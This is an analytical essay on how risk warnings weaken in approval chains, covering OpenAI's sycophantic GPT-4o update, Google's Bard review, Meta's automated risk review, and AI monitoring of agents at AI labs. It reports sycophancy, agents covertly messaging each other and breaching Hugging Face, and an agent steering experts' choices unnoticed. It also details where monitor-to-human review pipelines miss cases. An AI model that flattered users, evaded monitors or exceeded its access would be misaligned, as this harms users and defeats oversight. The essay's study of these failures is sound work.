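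They also describe a more specific warning. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them the team had found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Both could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. In that case, whoever made the decision may have heard only that the model felt off, even though the testers had already named and described the problem.

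A doubt like this can easily get weaker as it moves up the approval chain. Suppose a tester has several odd conversations with the model and reports that it gushes. Whoever collects the results writes that some testers had concerns about tone, and puts this below the scores and the trial results. The summary keeps the percentages but leaves out the conversations that made the tester uneasy, so the executive sees three good results and one vague complaint. Boisjoly also had no numbers for his concern before the Challenger launch.

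Testers could instead attach five or six typical conversations to the summary. An executive could read them in a few minutes, and wouldn't need to be an expert to see what is wrong with praising the idea of a soggy cereal cafe.

### The case for releasing it

The decision was easier to defend at the time than it is now. The trial measured real users' reactions, while the doubts came from a small group relying partly on taste. People who have spent years shaping a chatbot's voice may dislike a change that everyone else enjoys. If a vague feeling were enough to stop an update, OpenAI would stop many good ones. The company also expected the change to be subtle and knew it could restore the old version quickly.

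Whether good test results should outweigh a tester's doubt depends on whether the tests could have detected the problem. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 updates have a serious fault in behaviour, and that testers have doubts about 80 of those and 270 of the 900 good ones. An update that testers doubt has a 23% chance of being bad (80 out of 350). Suppose a user trial then stops 80% of the bad updates and 10% of the good ones. Of the doubted updates that pass the trial, 16 are bad and 243 are good, so the risk falls to 6% and releasing looks reasonable.

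But if the trial can't detect the fault, the risk is still 23% after the model passes. If users reward the fault, a good result should make the company slightly more worried. These figures are invented, but OpenAI seems to have made the mistake of treating the trial as evidence about a problem it couldn't reveal. A 23% risk would have justified spending a few more days finding out what bothered the testers.

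The quick withdrawal only partly limited the damage. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, but going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The cases continued through the spring and summer, so an update that lasted a few days can't explain most of them.

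### Promised changes and the evidence since

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trial results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

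The promise about impressions addresses the April failure most directly, but it is hard to check from outside because a launch that testers block may never become public. The models are easier to judge. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange", warning staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures on which the April update had done well, so the testers still faced that pressure.

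OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It still scored highest for sycophancy among the company's models (Silberling, 2026, *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*). Its newer models therefore score lower, which is some evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously in training. This doesn't show whether a bad score or a tester's unease can stop a launch.

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 by several weeks in the summer of 2026, after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity (Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). But cybersecurity was already grounds for blocking a release under the Preparedness Framework, and the objection came from a government. A few employees who dislike a popular model's personality have much less power to delay its release.

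## Product risk review at Google and Meta

OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but their doubt seems to have weakened by the time it reached whoever made the decision. At Google two years earlier, in March 2023, two reviewers recommended that the company hold back its chatbot Bard, and the head of their group reportedly removed the recommendation from their assessment. Senior executives then approved the launch. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has since switched to software for most of the first screening of its products.

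### The Bard assessment

Google built a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the company's leaders became more willing to take risks. The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* describes a meeting at which Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council to fast-track AI projects. Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation group that reviewed products against Google's AI principles, attended the meeting. In a recording, she summed up Walker's message for her staff as "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line". Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

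Google scored products in several categories for release readiness. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that Gennai told her group in December that child safety still required 100%, but that "80, 85 percent" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Her reviewers knew what the company wanted before they assessed Bard, though a company can reasonably accept a lower score in one category, and Gennai was open with her staff about it.

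Google also asked other employees to try Bard. One wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another wrote that its scuba-diving advice could kill someone. In February, an employee posted a note asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the note.

The two reviewers submitted their risk evaluation in March. They thought Bard was not ready despite its safeguards. The press accounts of what happened next rely on unnamed people familiar with the process, and Gennai replied to each outlet.

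| | People who spoke to the press | Gennai |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation to block the launch | She took it out | Reviewers were not supposed to give one, because Bard was an experiment |
| How serious the risks were | She played them down | She "corrected inaccurate assumptions" |
| The list of risks | No detail | She added to it |
| The decision | She overruled the evaluation | A group of senior leaders in product, research and business made it |

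Most of these claims are compatible. Gennai could have lengthened the list of risks, removed the recommendation and passed the result to the leaders who decided. Her reply about the recommendation sounds more like an explanation than a denial. The claims conflict over severity, which could be settled only by comparing the two versions of the document.

Her explanation has some merit, since it is sensible for reviewers to describe what might go wrong and for executives to weigh those risks against the benefits of a launch. But reviewers can make recommendations and still leave the decision to executives, which is why OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes them. If Bard's reviewers lost the right to make recommendations because Google called the product an experiment, using that label made the review less strict. Bloomberg's sources said Google's leaders also expected the public to be more forgiving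 of products called experiments.

### What the executives could have known

An executive who read only Gennai's version would have seen a list of possible harms, perhaps a longer one than the reviewers wrote, but would not have learned that the two reviewers thought the launch should wait. If Gennai had also softened the descriptions, the executive would have underestimated how bad the harms might be.

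She had other ways to find out, though. The February note was in an internal message group, and Bard was easy to examine. Unlike a booster joint, a chatbot can be tested from an executive's desk, for example by asking it how to land a plane. The leaders who approved Bard also attached conditions, including disclaimers and more safeguards, so they evidently knew it had faults. It is hard to believe that the edit kept them from knowing that Bard made things up.

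The edit mattered more because it removed a disagreement. An executive who approves a product against a written recommendation has to explain why on the record, while one who approves it from a list of risks and safeguards doesn't have to overrule anyone. Gennai could have sent the original evaluation with her corrections in a separate note, so that the leaders saw both the mistakes she had found and the conclusion she disagreed with. The leaders could also have asked what the reviewers recommended.

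Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and said it had released the chatbot as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. By its account, then, the reviewers influenced the launch. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google's safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Both investigations appeared within about a month of the launch, too early to show whether the reviewers had been right about the harm.

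Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions such as biometrics and features for children. By the end of the year, Google described a stricter process. Its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports that the company reviewed all generative AI projects and carried out more than 500 reviews, over twice as many as the year before. The increase addresses the complaint about products that skipped review, but not the complaint about Bard, which was reviewed. To address the complaint about Bard, Google would have to report how often its reviewers advised against a launch and what happened next.

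### Meta's questionnaire

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (May 2025) described internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had examined new features for privacy risks, harm to minors and the spread of false or toxic content, and product teams could not launch features without their approval.

| Step | Old process | Process in the 2025 documents |
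|---|---|---|
| Find the risks | Human reviewers | Software, from a questionnaire the product team fills in |
| Set requirements | Human reviewers | Software, usually in an "instant decision" |
| Confirm that the product meets them | Reviewers approve the launch | The product team |
| Get a full human review | Default | For new risks, or if the team wants more feedback |
| Check afterwards | Not described | Meta audits decisions that no person reviewed |

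This fast track would take nine in ten cases, whereas a fast track normally takes a minority. The newsletter publisher EMARKETER also cites a February 2025 report by The Information that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

Meta disputed NPR's description. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system applied rules that people had written in advance. For example, he said, the system could check a new product against a set of rules about deleting user data before a final human review. If the system flagged an issue, or the rules did not cover something, the case would go to a person.

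Sherman's distinction matters because software that applies a written rule about deletion is doing clerical work, probably better than a tired reviewer would, while software that decides whether a new feature might harm teenagers is making a judgement. Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", but the documents showed it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, youth risk, violent content and falsehoods. Sherman listed youth protection and AI governance among the first areas the new process would cover. Meta could still be right, since most changes to an app for teenagers are small, but that depends on how well the process separates the small changes from the others.

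That separation depends on the product team's answers. If the team doesn't recognise a risk, or describes a new feature as a variation on an old one, much as Boeing described MCAS to the FAA, the software may have nothing to flag. NPR also reported that product teams would decide whether to request a manual review, while Sherman described the system as sending cases to people automatically. Sherman's version is safer, but the system would still rely on the questionnaire.

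### The Federal Trade Commission's order

Meta can't simply abolish these reviews. It has been under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, since 2012. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* reports that the agreement requires privacy reviews for product updates. In 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Meta for breaking the agreement, along with stricter terms.

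The agreement gives Meta a strong reason to review even minor changes, which creates the volume of work that Meta now wants software to handle. It also protects privacy better than other interests, because a reviewer who thinks a feature will spread false stories can't appeal to a duty to review privacy. A duty to review also doesn't guarantee a thorough review, as the denials at Cigna showed.

According to the documents NPR saw, Meta would handle the European Union differently. Its headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about products and data in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly.

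### Speed, consistency and the experts' time

Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told employees in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams" and wanted to simplify decisions. Meta also argued that automation would apply its standards more consistently and free experts for difficult cases.

The best argument for automating reviews is that it would give experts more time for risky products. Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices reviewed a month. If software handled 90% of them, the same staff would have 180 left and could spend ten times as long on each, which could make the review of risky products much better. Reviewers who have to get through 1,800 cases a month may end up approving them without checking, as the people who signed foreclosure affidavits did. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years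 in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company can't have both speed and quality without more AI, though she wanted people to check the systems.

But in October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team, most of them held by people who reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relays a New York Times report. In a memo quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, Protti credited automation with "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" and told employees that "we don't need as many roles". So Meta used some of the time that automation saved to lower its costs. The cuts were small compared with the more than 3,000 people who focused mainly on privacy, according to an older, undated version of Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*, but that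 number probably includes many people who don't review products.

Former employees objected mainly to giving product teams so much of the review work. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them on how quickly they launch products, not mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Another former employee called the change almost self-defeating, because outsiders scrutinize each new Meta product and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously.

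Krieger left three years before the new process began, so he could not describe how it worked. Meta now says that privacy is core to how it evaluates its engineering teams, which would partly answer his point. But an engineer who gains more from launching than from finding a privacy problem would still have a reason to fill in the form optimistically.

### What an audit would find

Meta's main assurance in 2025 was that it audited the automated decisions. Suppose software decides 1,620 cases a month and lets a serious problem through in 1% of them, or about 16. An auditor who examines 100 random cases a month will come across one such problem on average, and none in more than a third of months. An audit of that size could show that the software was failing badly, but it would miss most of the individual problems. It would also come after the decision, when the product might already have millions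 of users.

The auditor also needs her own information. If she relies on the same questionnaire as the software, she will probably miss whatever the product team left out, and a second check that misses the same things as the first adds little. She would do better to open the product and compare it with the team's answers.

### The system in 2026

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes a broader system that covers privacy, safety, security and legal requirements. In most cases AI makes a first pass, and manual work is "the fallback". Experts double-check the AI's work for accuracy, conduct ongoing oversight and concentrate on new or high-impact problems.

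"Double-checking" seems more likely to mean that experts look at a sample of cases after launch than that an expert looks at every case before it. The Week reported in October that AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them afterwards. High-risk or new products would still go to people first. Meta has not published how many cases take each route, or how often its experts disagree with the AI.

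Two changes affect the weakness in the questionnaire. First, the AI can now fill in part of the paperwork, which used to take experts hours. A busy team may accept a wrong answer already on the form, and a system that helped write the answers is a poor check on them. Second, Meta uses AI to scan code for possible violations. This check is much more independent because code shows what a product does with data even if the team described it badly. It should work well for a rule about deleting data, but it will probably reveal less about whether a feature encourages bullying.

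Senior experts make the critical decisions for products that no existing requirement covers, including some AI products. Meta turns those decisions into requirements for later products. A committee of independent directors meets at least quarterly and receives briefings on the privacy programme and an outside assessment of it. The privacy group EPIC still opposes the whole approach and argues that AI cannot accurately assess risks that are partly social.

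### Chatbot rules with many approvals

People can also approve things they should have stopped. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* revealed the contents of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages told employees and contractors what behaviour to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

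The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent false stories about living people if it added a disclaimer.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them. Stone acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently and said it had not revised other passages Reuters had raised. The company declined to share the new version. Senator Ed Markey, who had urged Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, noted that Meta called the passage an error but still found its inclusion "inexplicable".

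A typing mistake seems unlikely. The document gave examples of what a chatbot could tell a child about the child's looks and prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so somebody had thought about where to draw the line. The document warned that its standards were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", which makes sense for rules that mark the limit of what Meta would tolerate, but Stone did not defend the passage on those grounds.

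Three careful and independent departments should very rarely let a bad rule through, and most people who read this one would have objected at once. An inability to spot the problem is therefore unlikely to explain the failure. Perhaps most of the approvers never read the passage and assumed that another department had. Perhaps they read it and accepted it because they shared an idea of what the product needed. Or each department may have answered only its own question, with the lawyers considering whether the rule was legal and the engineers whether they could train a model to follow it. In that case, the ethicist may have been the only approver who considered whether a chatbot should flirt with a child.

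Reuters did not report which of these happened, and one passage that journalists picked out of 200 pages can't establish how often Meta's approvers missed something. But the passage does show that a list of approving departments is weak evidence of scrutiny. Meta's leaders would have learned more from a note by each approver stating which pages they had read and which question they had answered.

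The mistake also affected more than one product, because staff and contractors used the rules to train chatbots across Meta's apps. The company's Risk Review now works in a similar way when it turns experts' decisions into requirements that software can apply to thousands of products. Software can apply even a bad requirement more reliably than people can. An auditor who checks only whether the software followed the requirement won't notice that the requirement itself is bad.

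## AI screening ahead of human reviewers at AI labs

Meta uses AI for the first risk review of new products. AI companies also use AI to check their own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing code or running experiments, with little supervision. Other AI models, called monitors, read the records of what the agents did and flag anything that looks harmful or forbidden. People then read a small part of what the monitors flag.

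In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected what the companies have published about this. They work at Apollo Research, one of the outside groups that assessed GPT-4o. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents, starting with the work, then its review, and finally the decisions. They worry that a company could hand its research to agents that pursue the wrong goals, and that nobody would notice because other AI models were doing the checking.

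### From 100,000 flags to 50 transcripts

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Each session leaves a transcript. Monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, automatic filters and AI-written summaries narrow these down, and people read about 50.

| Stage at Anthropic | Transcripts a week | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
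| Agents' sessions on the most-used internal platform | 50 to 100 million (estimate) | |
| Monitors flag | about 100,000 | 1 or 2 in 1,000 |
| People read | about 50 | 1 in 2,000 |

People therefore read one flag in 2,000, and about one transcript in every one to two million.

Anthropic has not published the total in the first row. Pistillo and colleagues estimated it at 50 to 100 million transcripts, given that 100,000 flags are one or two in every thousand transcripts. They took both flag figures from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, and the figure of 50 from the company's August 2026 risk report. The estimate is rough because all of these numbers are rounded and cover only one platform.

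It also counts only the people whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour. According to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, employees who work with Claude often report odd behaviour too, especially in the first days of a new model, and human reviewers check code before it enters the company's shared codebases. But Anthropic acknowledged that month that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", so some of those code reviews may be weaker than they sound.

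### What the filter has to get right

The fact that people read only one in a million transcripts doesn't by itself show that the review is failing. Suppose that 20 of 50 million transcripts a week contain something serious. A team that read 50 transcripts a week at random would find one of them about once every 960 years. Now suppose that the team still reads 50 a week, but the monitors flag 90% of the serious cases, the filter passes on 90% of those, and the readers recognise 90% of the serious cases that reach them. The team would then catch about 15 of the 20 each week.

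If the filter passed on only 10% of the serious cases, the team would catch one or two. The team would still read 50 transcripts a week, and the published counts would look the same.

These stages also miss more than an ordinary approval chain would, where three independent reviewers with 10% miss rates let through only 0.1% of bad proposals. Here each stage sees only what the previous one passed on, so a case is lost if any stage misses it. With the same 10% miss rates, the three stages together miss 27%. Adding another filter would spare the human reviewers some false alarms but lose more of the real cases. A second monitor that read everything separately would help, provided it didn't tend to miss the same cases as the first.

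Nobody yet knows how well the whole chain works. Apollo Research has planted problems in agents' records to measure what some monitors miss (a seeded-flaw test), but it tested monitors that block risky actions while an agent works, not those that produce the 100,000 weekly flags. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people later in the chain. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had not extensively tested its AI summaries or its human reviewers, and OpenAI has not yet set standards for how reliable its reviewers should be. Apollo runs such tests for AI companies, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the companies' own statements support its point.

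There is some evidence on how far to trust AI models as checkers. Anthropic said in February that it trusted the Claude models that help to run and score its safety tests mainly because of "dozens of hours of human review of their outputs". That review is a real check, but a small one compared with the volume of work. Investigators also used AI tools on the records of the agents that hacked Hugging Face. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, calling those tools "super, super unreliable".

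Outsiders with access could help settle the matter. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices and track figures like these. The public might still learn little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered the speed of research, not monitoring, but it shows how much evidence can be withheld from the public. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

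### OpenAI's figures and the time a review takes

OpenAI's March 2026 account of its monitoring implies that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' sessions were sent up for review. Pistillo and colleagues derived the same range. This is 10 to 200 times the share that people read at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's review is better. OpenAI's figure is several months older, covers only coding agents, and counts sessions sent up for review, which people may not have read carefully.

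The two companies' reviews also seem to serve different purposes. OpenAI expects its staff to dismiss a flag as a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the session, and within a few days when a model is new. That is soon enough to learn how a model tends to behave, but much too late to stop an agent during a task.

Even a prompt human review may not stop an agent quickly. In a case OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the run.

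Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a sudden surge in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could read only 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take almost two years. This probably overstates the problem. Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags in a normal week, so 5,000 would matter only if they all got through the filter. People read 50 a week now, but they may be able to read far more in an emergency, as Pistillo and colleagues partly concede.

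### Early warnings before the Hugging Face incident

A flag is useful only if the person who reads it can act on it or passes it to someone who can. OpenAI had at least two warnings before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which summarises the company's technical report.

Around the end of May, an internal team noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another and sometimes reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a cybersecurity tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to the same kind of messages. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

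People saw both warnings, but Axios names nobody above the on-call staff who heard about either before the break-in. It is also unclear whether the on-call staff knew what the other team had seen a month earlier. The June alert was easier to dismiss on its own because the agents were taking hacking tests, which could be expected to produce some suspicious activity. The two warnings together showed that the behaviour had been going on for weeks. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

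The on-call staff were in much the same position as Stanley Reinartz on the evening before the Challenger launch, when he decided that the engineers' concern did not need to go to Level II. People at that level have to settle most things themselves, or their superiors would get more alerts than they could handle. But deciding whether to stop is separate from deciding whether to tell anyone. OpenAI could have let the test continue and still sent a short note to whoever was responsible for all such tests.

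The incident is weaker evidence about AI monitors. Gioino reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing, but the company had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test in which the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### A coin flip behind the agent's advice

A person who approves an AI agent's proposal is in the position of Aghion and Tirole's superior, who has formal authority but less information than the subordinate. Anthropic has tested how much people's own judgement affects the decision in that situation.

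In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professionals trained in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with Anthropic's Claude Code agent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) that all of them had passed a test of the subject and that 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

The task was about a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members paid advice. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the programme or end it, and would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%. The board had not defined productivity. Each analyst therefore had to make four choices on the way to a recommendation, and Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

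| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes over time between the two groups of farms | Compare levels, adjusting for differences between farms |
| Farms covered | Those that enrolled | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce |
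| Recommendation | Extend the programme | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but each of the first four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change the answer.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and decision. The agent had instructions to make an honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts were not told about the coin flip or the instructions, and none of them guessed.

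On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent advised, the agent's advice, which was set by a coin flip, determined about 72% of these decisions. In the other 28%, the analysts would have chosen the same option whatever the agent advised, and that option matched the advice half the time.

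KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study, reports that the agent gave its opinion first in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, 60% switched.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which could be chance in a group of 50 (p = 0.069). Its indirect influence was probably larger. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme from the coin flips alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer.

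A superior would not have learned any of this from the analysts' explanations. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An executive who received one of these reports would have seen a human expert's name on it and reasonably assumed that the expert had weighed the options.

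#### How far the result reaches

The main comparison is strong because it was randomized by coin flip. The comparison with the eleven people who did the same analysis without AI is much weaker. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. They also took a median of 90 minutes, against 65 with the agent. But 55% of eleven is only six analyses, and according to the other Chinese article, these people chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the rest. If the difference is real, the agent made the work more accurate while taking over many of the choices.

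Herdağdelen and colleagues used a single task with invented data. Their analysts knew the methods but not farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers publicly registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. They also told the agent to take sides, which agents normally aren't told to do. That matters less than it seems, because an agent without such instructions picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Two reviewers who each consult that agent would probably get the same advice, so their agreement would be poor evidence that either was right.

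The trial's biggest difference from a safety review is that neither option was wrong. The analysts were following good advice on a matter of taste, and they might have resisted a bad proposal. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) comes closer to testing that, because it used a data-science test that people could fail. Among 20 professionals using the same agent, those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but they finished less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated more may simply have been weaker at the task.

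### The decisions that people still make

AI companies have handed less of their decision-making to AI than any other part of their work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at the companies still set the broad direction of research and make the major decisions to go ahead or stop. These people include chief executives, chief scientists, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and safety committees.

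Anthropic says Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the company's research that it has measured. It says Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning agents do most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the results. In one recent project, the agents designed every experiment, and Anthropic wrote that setting the direction was "the only meaningful role a human played".

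Anthropic said in a November 2026 filing with the US securities regulator that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research. It has not said which decisions. Pistillo and colleagues suggest candidates including expensive training runs, the release of a model inside or outside the company, and any weakening of the oversight of agents. The last seems the most important to reserve for humans, since a mistake there would make later mistakes harder to notice.

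A list would at least establish who has to sign, but that person might still only accept an agent's recommendation, and the trial gives some reason to suspect they would. An executive who approves a training run based on a plan, test results and a summary that all came from agents makes the decision only formally.

### Can people read more?

The companies' best argument for AI screening is that people couldn't review everything themselves. At ten minutes per transcript, reading everything on Anthropic's main platform would take 200,000 to 400,000 people working full time, so some automatic filter is unavoidable. Reading only the flagged transcripts would take about 400 people.

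People also slow the work down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. Anthropic says Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for someone to respond. Its *When AI builds itself* says that delegating more AI development to AI is speeding up the company's work. Each remaining human check therefore holds up more work than it used to.

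Pistillo and colleagues accept that the volume is too great, but conclude instead that reviewers who can't keep up will either approve work without really checking it, as the signers of foreclosure affidavits did, or pass more of the checking to AI. As agents take over more abstract work, such as choosing what to study, people may also lose track of why the agents are doing what they do. Both outcomes seem likely, though the evidence so far is mostly the companies' own warnings and small studies.

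The volume of transcripts justifies using a filter, but not limiting human review to 50. At ten minutes each, 50 transcripts take one person about a day. Even if each were a long session that took an hour to read, two people could finish them in a week. Anthropic could have people read 500, including some that the filter had discarded. If the additional 450 were harmless week after week, the company would have much better reason to trust the filter.

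## Measures that test or strengthen a chain of reviewers

Having people read some of what a filter discards is a form of second check. Hospitals have used second checks for decades, and many require two nurses to verify certain medicines before a patient receives them. Researchers can watch the nurses and later compare each dose with the doctor's order, so there is much better evidence on double-checking than on executives' approvals.

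### Two nurses checking one dose

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) reported on 298 nurses in a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers recorded how the nurses prepared, checked and gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors.

Hospital policy required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. The two nurses had to work separately, without telling each other what the drug or the amount should be.

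| How nurses checked these doses | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| With one nurse sharing details that could influence the other | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incompletely, or with no second check | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 per 100 without one, counting even small departures from instructions. After allowing for other differences, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that a second check lowered the odds of an error by 11%, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It also can't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses did only 36 of them.

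For the other 1,577 doses, mostly of less risky medicines, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check. They did so for 416 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Only seven of these checks were independent, so a lack of independence can't fully explain why the compulsory checks achieved so little. A nurse who asks for help because she is unsure about a dose gives her colleague a real question to answer. But nurses who ask may also be more careful in ways the researchers did not measure.

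Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, describes a later trial that enforced independence. In simulations, 82 nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes in independent pairs. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%. If two nurses who each miss 33.7% of errors had missed them independently, the pair would have caught

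1 − 0.337 × 0.337 = 88.6%.

The second check therefore removed about a third of the misses, whereas a fully independent check would have removed two-thirds. The one-third figure is close to what the nuclear handbook's formula for high dependence predicts, though the match may be a coincidence.

Part of the shortfall came from people checking less carefully when they knew somebody else would also check. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. For them, a second check brought no significant improvement. Experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% in pairs, so working in pairs cut their misses by about half.

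Second checks in the Sydney hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The ISRCTN (2026) registration for a British study that has yet to recruit participants cites an estimate that double-checking costs the National Health Service between £412 million and £1.28 billion a year.

Westbrook is campaigning for hospitals to drop compulsory double-checking and let nurses decide when to double-check. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines and found no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. But the research is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) found only 13 relevant studies, which varied widely in quality.

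Her case is convincing for the checks nurses actually perform on busy wards, but weaker for independent checks by experienced people. A hospital has to pay for thousands of second checks a day. An AI company makes few major release decisions, so it could easily afford to have a second expert examine the raw test results before seeing the first expert's conclusion.

### When another reviewer makes things worse

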